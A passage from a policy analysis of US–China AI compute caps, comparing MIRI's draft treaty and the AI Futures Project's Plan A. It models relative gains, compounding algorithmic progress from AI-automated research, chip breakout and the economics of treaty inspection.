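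As in the simplified attack model, *k* is the expected harm divided by the difference in gains. Suppose the rival's extra compute raises its chance of reaching a decisive capability by *d*. If that capability would cost the state *L*, and all other uses of the extra compute would cost it *h*, then

k = (dL + h)/(W − V).

Suppose the narrowing cap is worth 4 units to the United States and 7 to China, and China's extra chips raise its chance of a decisive capability by *d* = 10 percentage points. That capability would do the United States 100 units of harm, and the extra chips would do 1 unit of other harm. (These numbers are invented.) The expected harm is 11 units, so *k* is 11/3, or about 3.7, and the United States refuses because *k* is above 4/3. If the agreement also included a perfectly effective ban on decisive systems, *k* would fall to 1/3 and the United States would accept the same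 quotas. An imperfect ban could be enough if it kept *d* below 3 percentage points, because the United States refuses once the expected harm exceeds its own gain of 4 units.

The argument has four premises:

- Some level of capability separates AI that could decide a conflict from AI that could not.
- Governments can locate that level before anyone reaches it.
- Compute tracks capability closely enough for a limit on compute to keep AI below that level.
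- A large number of permitted systems cannot do the work of a banned one.

### The MIRI draft: a low limit on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 took about 21 times that much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Both countries would also ban research that advances general AI.

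Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of that size could break the ban only slowly.

The draft limits the size of training runs and sets no quota for either country's stock of chips, although a council of the two governments could limit how many chips the world makes each year. Both countries could easily reach the training limit. At 40 percent of rated speed, China could complete about 50 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a day with its 10 units of compute, and the United States could complete about 500 with its 100 units. Chinese inspectors could stop the Americans from using their extra compute for experiments, but the United States could still run far more copies of finished models than China.

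The two countries would also keep models of unequal quality. Developers could continue using pre-treaty models and adapt them with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. American companies keep their best models private, so unless China stole them, the present American lead of about seven months could last as long as the treaty. Beijing would probably object to that. Washington would object that it could no longer use its chips to build better models than China's. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

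A compute ceiling has been compared to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited each American and Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons but let both countries keep the larger warheads they already had. The treaty shows that rivals can accept a limit on size without agreeing on numbers. But each superpower could already destroy the other in 1974, so neither depended on the treaty for its survival.

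### Plan A: a limit that rises

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends a much higher limit. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. At the start, each country declares its compute and the world pauses new training while governments negotiate, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

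In the plan that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes, the two countries then let AI advance under a common ceiling on capability, which they raise together in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the best human experts and use it to work on making later systems safe. The post's author contributed some of the plan's text.

Plan A lets both countries build many more chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives two reasons. Governments can get more capable AI through more chips or better algorithms, and inspectors can guard chips, while algorithms leak to secret projects. Developers with plenty of compute can also use safer methods that are less efficient.

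A common ceiling makes the best permitted models equally good, but one country can still run more systems than the other. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the American economy growing by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years and could overwhelm its rival. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

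This safeguard is a sign that Plan A's limit is too high for the threshold argument to work alone. Millions of expert-level systems could design weapons or run factories, so a country with far fewer of them would have good reason to worry. Beijing would probably object if the United States could run many more of these systems. Washington would probably object to losing its lead in quality, and some critics think the plan favours China for that reason. Both sides would also keep small reserves of chips to fall back on if the deal collapsed. China might dislike this arrangement because the plan would divide the reserves roughly according to the balance of power before the deal.

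### Finding the threshold in advance

Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before developers train it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this uncertainty as a reason to err toward limits that are too low, because a limit that is too high could allow a catastrophe. The proposed ceiling would have prohibited even DeepSeek-V3.

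Strategically decisive capability may not have a single threshold. AI that could disable a power grid might not help locate submarines. A cap that rules out every decisive use has to be below the level needed for the easiest one, and governments may not know which use that is.

Plan A avoids choosing a number at the start, but governments then have to agree each time they raise the ceiling. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling their disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think it is fine and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than no deal, and invited suggestions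 for a better one.

Concerns about relative gains could make these arguments bitter. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a common danger does not settle who keeps the lead or who sets the thresholds. Each government would be tempted to call its own next model safe and its rival's dangerous.

A fixed FLOP limit leaves less room for this, because both governments know the terms when they sign. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

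### When less compute buys the same capability

A FLOP limit works only if a given amount of compute keeps producing about the same capability. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer by the Canadian AI company Cohere, warns that factors other than compute also affect what a model can do, and that capability alone does not determine risk.

The main difficulty is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls to a third every year. If that continued, by about 2031 a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match Grok 4, which took about 500 times as much compute in 2025. The safe size for an unmonitored cluster would also fall, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. The draft therefore bans research as well as large training runs. Its supporters hope to enforce the research ban through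 interviews and whistleblowers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan argues that sudden breakthroughs that work with little compute are rare. That is more reassuring for a ten-year agreement than for one lasting several decades, because a single breakthrough could make the limit useless.

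Some people would let algorithms keep improving and restrict the supply of chips instead. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that heavy restrictions would provide an extra 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, though he gave no calculation. On this view, a cap could delay a decisive system even if it could not prevent one permanently.

### Ten times as many permitted systems

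A country with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many permitted systems. Whether the larger number makes up for the systems' limited quality depends partly on how often one system succeeds at a dangerous task, such as finding a way into a military network. The table shows the chance of at least one success for a country that can make 1,000 attempts and a rival that can make 10,000, assuming the attempts are independent.

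| Success rate per attempt | With 1,000 attempts | With 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The larger stock of chips helps most when the permitted systems have a small but not negligible chance of success on each attempt. If the systems are good at the task, both countries succeed, and if they are very bad at it, both almost certainly fail. A cap that only just prevents reliable success could therefore make the gap in chips more important. The gap is harmless only if the cap is low enough that even 10,000 attempts would probably all fail. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit of extra attempts is probably smaller than the figures in the table.

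Other military work does not depend on reaching a capability threshold. Ten times as many AI systems can translate roughly ten times as many intercepted messages, even if no single system is exceptional.

A country with extra chips can also get better answers from the same model by letting it work longer on each problem, as in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. The MIRI draft concentrates on training, and its designers say controls on running models would be more invasive.

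Existing models may already be useful in a conflict. Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack on a company network, and the MIRI draft would let Anthropic keep running it. In written testimony to the House committee on competition with China in April 2026, Chan said that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence. This means that *h* is above zero, though it doesn't show that today's models could decide a war. *h* might fall during a long freeze, because defenders would have time to find and fix the weaknesses that a fixed set of models can exploit.

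### Where a low cap works best and what it costs

A low cap works best before anyone has trained a decisive system. After that, inspectors would have to control how countries run the system as well as what they train. A low cap is also more useful to a government that fears sudden defeat than to one that worries mainly about export markets or everyday cyberattacks, because extra chips still matter in those areas.

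The main drawback of these caps is that everyone forgoes the AI they prohibit. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft would give up beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Their exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology would reduce the loss.

These losses make a refusal more likely. Suppose each country loses 2 units of benefits under the limit, so that the narrowing cap is worth 2 to the United States and 5 to China. The United States then refuses if *d* is above 1 percent, compared with 3 percent without these losses. If the United States instead loses 3 units and China loses 1, the American gain is 1, and the United States refuses if there is any chance of a decisive Chinese capability.

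The United States might well lose more than China from caps this low. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services rather than aim for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at every mental task. Existing models and specialised systems could do much of what those policymakers want.

Plan A would give up much less. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe an economy that still roughly doubles every year during the slowdown. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent with ten well-managed years of Plan A, 50 percent with a ten-year slowdown that relies on harsh compute caps, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are one co-author's estimates about his own plan. The 50 percent estimate is for caps with no exceptions for safety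 research, while the MIRI draft would allow some for safety evaluations.

A cap that might collapse gives less protection. Another Plan A author puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 percent. In the original example, China's extra chips raise its chance of a decisive capability by 10 percentage points when nothing bans such systems. If the ban has an even chance of collapsing while China keeps the chips, *d* is about 5 percent. The expected harm to the United States is then 6 units, more than its gain of 4, so it refuses. A fixed end date could make matters worse. Finke warns that developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing to race again.

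## How a small compute advantage can compound through AI research

Even if the United States and China both keep to a cap that fixes the ratio of their chips, the country with slightly more compute could pull further ahead in AI capabilities each year. This is because some of the chips go to research on better algorithms, which make the next round of research easier.

In *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996), the political scientist John Matthews argued that relative gains matter most when they are cumulative, meaning that a state that gains more today will find it easier to gain more tomorrow. Suppose an agreement leaves one country 1 unit ahead. After ten rounds, the gap would be 6.2 units if it grew by 20 percent each round, but only 0.1 if it shrank by 20 percent each round. The government that is behind could sensibly refuse the agreement if it expected the gap to grow and accept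 it if it expected the gap to shrink.

Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* models a similar process. Two states bargain over territory in successive periods, and how they divide it in one period determines each side's chances of winning a war in the next. Liberman, by contrast, expected that relative-gains concerns would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, partly because there were several great powers and partly because the countries that threaten each other most would make only small relative gains from trade. Neither reason applies well to AI, where the two leading countries are also each other's main rivals.

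### A model of compounding

Let *A* be the quality of a country's algorithms, so that a country that doubles *A* needs half as much compute for the same result. Let *K* be the compute it uses for AI research (this *K* has nothing to do with Grieco's *k*). If AI systems do all the research, total research effort is *A* × *K*, because better algorithms let the same chips do more work. The growth rate of *A* is then

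(AK)^ε · A^(−β) = K^ε · A^(ε−β).

The exponent ε measures how much research speeds up with more compute. If ε is 0.5, doubling the compute makes algorithms improve only 41 percent faster, because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.75, each doubling of *A* would slow progress by about 40 percent if research effort stayed the same.

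Better algorithms therefore make AI researchers more productive (the ε in the exponent of *A*), but they also make further progress harder, because researchers have already found the easier ideas (the −β). The economist Charles Jones devised the underlying equation in 1995, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applied it to AI.

If ε is below β, the leader's growth slows as its algorithms improve, and in the long run both countries' algorithms improve at the same rate. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

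A₁/A₂ = (K₁/K₂)^(ε/(β−ε)).

Suppose a country has 1.2 times as much research compute as its rival, and ε is 0.5. If β is 0.75, the exponent is 0.5/(0.75 − 0.5) = 2, and the leader's algorithms end up 1.2² = 1.44 times as good. If β is 0.6, the exponent is 0.5/(0.6 − 0.5) = 5, and its algorithms end up about 2.5 times as good. The leader also has 1.2 times as many chips, so it has about 1.7 times its rival's effective compute in the first case and about 3 times in the second.

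These leads take a long time to develop. The table assumes that both countries start with equally good algorithms, that their compute stays fixed, and that the follower's algorithms initially improve at a rate of threefold per year.

| β (with ε = 0.5) | Lead in algorithms after 3 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.44 |
| 0.6 | 1.26 | 1.63 | 2.49 |
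| 0.5 | 1.37 | 2.85 | No limit |

When ε equals β, the two effects of better algorithms cancel out. Each country then improves at a constant rate, and the leader's lead grows forever because its rate is higher. When ε is above β, progress speeds up. With β at 0.4, the leader's algorithms become infinitely good in the equation after 8.3 years, and the follower's do about nine and a half months later. No real technology becomes infinitely good, so the equation must fail before then, but the follower would still have very little time to respond.

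If ε is below β and the two countries have equal compute, a lead in algorithms from before the cap fades. If ε is above β, the country with better algorithms improves faster even with equal compute, so an equal cap would not stop it from pulling away.

### What the model leaves out

With β at 0.75, a 10:1 advantage in research compute would eventually make American algorithms 100 times as good as Chinese ones. If algorithms improve threefold each year, that is a lag of 4.2 years, but Chinese models have actually trailed by about seven months. Copying explains some of the difference, since the equation assumes that neither country learns from the other. It also assumes that AI does all the research, but until recently people did almost all of it.

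A compute advantage could matter much more once AI systems, rather than people, do AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If two countries have equally many human researchers and one has ten times the compute, its software improves 10^0.45, or 2.8, times as fast. If AI systems running on those chips do all the labour, that country also has ten times the labour, and its software improves ten times as fast.

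Experiments could hold back AI researchers too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, with final training runs taking the rest. They cite similar estimates for Chinese companies. If experiments are the bottleneck, a huge number of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results, which would slow the feedback loop in both countries. But a larger stock of chips would become more valuable, because the country with fewer chips couldn't make up the difference with clever software.

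Each additional AI researcher may also find less than the one before. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low apples. Some evidence comes from a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that METR, an American non-profit that assesses AI systems, gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised entry. Human contributors had needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 percent of extra speed. The agents found some improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. If most AI research is like this, ten times as many agents would add little to a country's lead. But NanoGPT is a small model that people had already improved 82 times, so there may have been unusually few easy gains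 left.

### Estimates of ε and β

Nobody has measured ε and β separately for AI research, but the ratio ε/β is easier to estimate. If progress is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of algorithmic quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both quality and effort to triple each year, so the ratio is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. In the simple model, a ratio of 1 is the boundary between a limited lead and an unlimited one.

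The simple model assumes, however, that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises research effort by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on this index than Claude Opus 4.7.

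Their rough estimate is that each point of capability raises productivity by 9 percent. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that the company's AI made them four times as productive. That works out to a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. The engineers probably exaggerated, so the true figure for the period may be lower. But the gain per point has probably risen over time, because recent models help researchers more than early ones did.

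With 9 percent, the compounding model gives a substantial but limited lead. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms then raises research effort by only about 0.6 percent, so the exponent on the compute ratio becomes ε/(β − 0.6ε), which is 2.5 when ε equals β. A 1.2:1 advantage in compute would eventually give a 1.58:1 advantage in algorithms, which is between the two examples in the table where the lead has a limit.

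This result could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that the full set of methods improves tenfold a year. The ratio ε/β would then be ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the lead would have no limit even at 9 percent. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than threefold a year, the ratio is below 1. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress was the most uncertain link, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

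### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best recent data come from one American company, Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research Claude does. By August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work with humans supervising, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. For more than 90 percent of the work, Claude did at least a large part of the task, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

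Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains. Claude, the company's own product, investigated how people and AI did each task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated the task was.

The index is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. The remaining work would then limit the overall speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

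Anthropic's published estimates of its own speed-up were below a doubling. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week investigation, reached a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's scores on its version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought Anthropic's public risk report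 in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It gave little weight to staff polls in which users of the newest model claimed to be 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports that METR might have overestimated the speed-up because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

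Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure because a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. If AI doubles research labour and the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress doubles under Greenblatt's equation. AI alone would have raised it only by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, so AI accounts for less than half of the gain. His argument doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since most research chips run experiments.

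AI agents also run on chips, so a larger stock helps whether the speed-up comes from agents or from experiments. This makes the disagreement less important for a cap. OpenAI's daily spending on agents for its median researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that the programmer Willison (2026) describes.

A doubled pace also doesn't prove that ε is above β. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones later. In the paper's model, progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can be above 1 before anyone can see an acceleration. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an extreme acceleration may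 be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Governments would therefore have to negotiate a cap without knowing whether a small lead would level off.

### What a cap would have to restrict

A proportional freeze on total stock would not hold the ratio of research compute steady. Suppose the United States uses 20 of its 100 units for AI research and China uses 5 of its 10. Compounding depends on this 4:1 ratio of research compute, which becomes a long-run ratio of 16:1 in algorithms if the exponent is 2. The United States could then move another 20 units from serving customers to research without breaking the freeze. That would raise the research ratio to 8:1 and the long-run ratio in algorithms to 64:1. China could also shift compute to research, but it has only 5 units left to move.

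Freezing the stocks would still remove one source of compounding. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can sustain an acceleration even when the feedback through algorithms is too weak to do so alone. A country that cannot add chips cannot reinvest its revenue this way, although it can still spend it on researchers and data.

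A training ceiling would not restrict smaller experiments, but it might still slow compounding because many algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the level of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms no longer raise capability, which stays at *T*² until the ceiling rises. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because their runs kept growing. A lasting ceiling would give researchers a reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

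The most direct remedy is to limit the compute each country may use for AI research. Tadepalli thinks his results favour such rules. If each country could use 5 units for research, neither would have a compute advantage in finding better algorithms, and both could use the rest of their chips for other work. In the example, the United States would give up three quarters of its research compute and China would give up none.

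Inspectors would struggle to enforce such a limit because an AI agent writing software for a bank uses chips in much the same way as one writing software for an AI laboratory. A company can sort its own chip use by purpose. Anthropic, for example, reported that about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026. But an inspector from a rival country would have to trust the company's records or read them closely.

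Reading records of what research chips are doing could give away the methods that each side wants to protect. Anthropic let METR see sensitive data, but then removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision by saying that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Washington would have the same objection to showing Chinese inspectors what its research chips were doing.

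Counting chips is much easier than checking how they are used, so governments might prefer a limit on total stock that is low enough to restrict research as well. If each country could have only 10 units, neither could use more than 10 for research, whatever its companies claimed to be doing. But this limit would also prevent all the useful work that the missing chips could have done, and the United States would have to give up 90 units.

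Equal limits on compute stock or on the compute used for research would stop the advantage from compounding only if ε is below β. If ε is above β, the United States, which probably has the better algorithms today, would keep extending its lead. China would then have reason to ask for more than equal limits, such as a ban on the research itself or access to American algorithms.

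## Stockpiles, chip factories and the danger of breakout

Compounding can give a country a growing lead even if both sides obey a cap. A country can also gain a lead by breaking the cap, either secretly or too quickly for its rival to respond. Its *breakout capacity* is how far and how fast it could exceed the limits if it stopped complying. Two countries with identical quotas can have very different breakout capacities, depending on how many chips inspectors have missed, how easily operators can switch declared chips to forbidden work, and how many new chips factories can make.

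### Hidden chips and switched chips

Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint slowdown, inspectors would look for every AI chip in both countries. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could trace many of the rest through the customer records of Nvidia and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. By the same estimate, a country that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive lead.

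If both countries hid the same percentage of their chips, the United States would have ten times as many hidden chips as China. With stocks of 100 and 10 units, hiding 1.5 percent would give the United States about 225,000 hidden H100e and China about 22,500. At 40 percent of rated speed, the American chips could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in nine weeks, while the Chinese chips would need 21 months.

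China could probably hide a larger share, though, because smugglers leave poor records. Epoch AI found direct evidence for only about 300,000 of the 660,000 H100e in its median estimate of smuggling. If the median is right and inspectors had only that evidence, they would miss about 360,000. Each government could therefore suspect that the other can hide more.

Ordinary computers are a much weaker route to breakout. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest training run on scattered chips at about 0.1 percent of the size of a leading model's training run. Training one leading model this way would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, and no government could use that many in secret.

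Declared chips are the larger danger because there are far more of them. If China switched its whole stock of 10 units from serving users to training, it could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about ten days. The United States could do the same with its own stock in one day. A training cap that doesn't limit chip stocks therefore works only if inspectors notice a switch almost immediately or equipment makes switching slow.

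*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests linking chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to users but not the volume of updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code. They could also ask each data centre for a register of its work, rerun a sample, and check that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run. They would have to rerun the sample in a data centre that both governments trust, and none exists yet.

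### Many chips or many factories

American companies own most of the world's AI chips but depend on foreign factories. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) points out that Taiwan makes and packages most AI chips, and that moving this work to the United States will take years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that countries relying on Taiwan for chips are exposed to disruption. China has far fewer chips but has its own factories. Forecasts of their output vary widely.

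Suppose a narrowing cap allows the United States 100 units of compute and China 30, and it collapses during a crisis that cuts the United States off from Taiwan. Assume for simplicity that China's factories make 10 units a year and American factories make too few to matter. In the first months the United States has more than three times as much compute as China, so it has the better chance of a quick breakout. China needs seven years to reach 100 units, or less than four if its output grows by half each year.

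A government that expects a breakout to succeed within a year should worry most about its rival's existing chips, while one that expects a long contest should worry about factories. A cap on chip stockpiles alone does not limit how fast either country could make new chips after leaving the agreement. Factories would matter even more if a war or a treaty penalty destroyed both countries' chips, because the country with its own factories could recover first.

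### How long a secret follower needs

Breakout is less tempting if the other side has time to respond. Gan models how this response time changes during an agreement in which both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research and keep adding chips. Of the four caps, the agreement is closest to a training ceiling with a ban on research that would make AI more capable.

The follower can advance in two ways: by its own research and by copying the leader. In the simplest version of the model, *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at a rate of

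a + δG.

Starting from a gap of *G*₀, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a) months.

With Gan's assumed six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, δ*G*₀/*a* must be about 3.9 in this version, so copying at first contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research. Copying contributes half as much once the gap has halved, and almost nothing near the end, when the follower moves at about a fifth of its original speed. This slowdown is why closing a six-month gap takes a year.

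The full model adds growth in compute. Each country's stock doubles every six months, and research speeds up with the square root of compute, so a given research programme runs twice as fast after a year and four times as fast after two. A follower that waits a year before breaking the agreement faces the same gap but needs only 8.6 months to close it, and one that waits two years needs 5.7 months.

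The leader's visible advantage has not changed, but the leader has less than half as much time to detect the breakout and restart its own programme. Detecting a breakout ten months after it began would be soon enough at the start of the agreement but too late a year into the agreement.

### When inspection costs more than the agreement is worth

Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough inspection to prevent a breakout. He values survival at 1 for each country and strategic control at 4, which the two countries expect to share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs it 0.2. These assumptions give four results:

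- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
- If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.
- A country that breaks out and meets no response gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- A country that keeps waiting while its rival breaks out gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Strategic control introduces relative gains, because a larger share for one country means a smaller share for the other. With the other numbers unchanged, a country gains more from a successful breakout than from compliance only if it values control at more than 2. If both governments valued control at less than that, neither would need to be monitored.

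A government that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme, which returns both countries to the race. It would want to, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Whether this threat deters cheating depends on how often inspectors would catch a breakout in time.

Let *m* be the average rate at which inspectors discover a breakout, in findings per month, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance that they miss it for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). A country complies if cheating is worth no more than complying:

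3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

Rearranging gives e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5/2.2, so *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The shorter the window, the more inspection the agreement needs.

Inspection costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. The rate *m* can therefore be no higher than 1.5/27, or 0.0556. An agreement can work only if the rate needed for deterrence is within this limit, which requires

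w ≥ 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

The time the follower needs to catch up falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the burden of deterring a breakout outweighs the benefits of the agreement.

| Month in which the breakout starts | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of the agreement after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
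| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 24 both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for the inspections.

Fairly weak inspection can pass the test. At the minimum rate, a breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time, and it is unattractive only because a country that gets caught loses so much. A government that wanted to keep the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent would need 0.192 findings per month at the start of the pause. That would reduce its payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Governments that fear a decisive defeat would probably demand a standard closer to this stricter one.

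### How much the end date depends on the inputs

Gan describes his numbers as illustrative, and no evidence supports the values he gives to survival and control. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. Small changes to the assumptions move it a long way:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
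| Inspection costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's secret programme also speeds up as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |

(With inspection at half the cost, the model stops at month 31.8 because the planned 36-month pause would then end before a new breakout could succeed.)

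The cost of inspection matters a great deal, but Gan's model counts only resources and leaves out the military and commercial secrets that inspectors could learn. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial equipment for verifying Plan A would cost less than $10 billion. If so, money might be a smaller obstacle than those secrets.

Whether the threat to restart is believable also depends on how dangerous a race would be. In Gan's simulation of AI development, unlike the simpler bargaining example, a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for a full 36-month pause. At those odds, a leader that discovers a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection deters it until safety research makes the threat believable, after 6.1 months. The agreement then works only until month 10.4. A more dangerous technology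 gives both countries more reason to agree but can make the agreement harder to enforce.

Gan also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat. In his example, a leader that ignored the breakout for the whole 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. For being overtaken to count as a defeat, the follower's temporary lead would have to be useful in itself, for instance by allowing a crippling cyberattack. If only the final result matters, the leader has much less to fear.

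### Inequality helps and hurts

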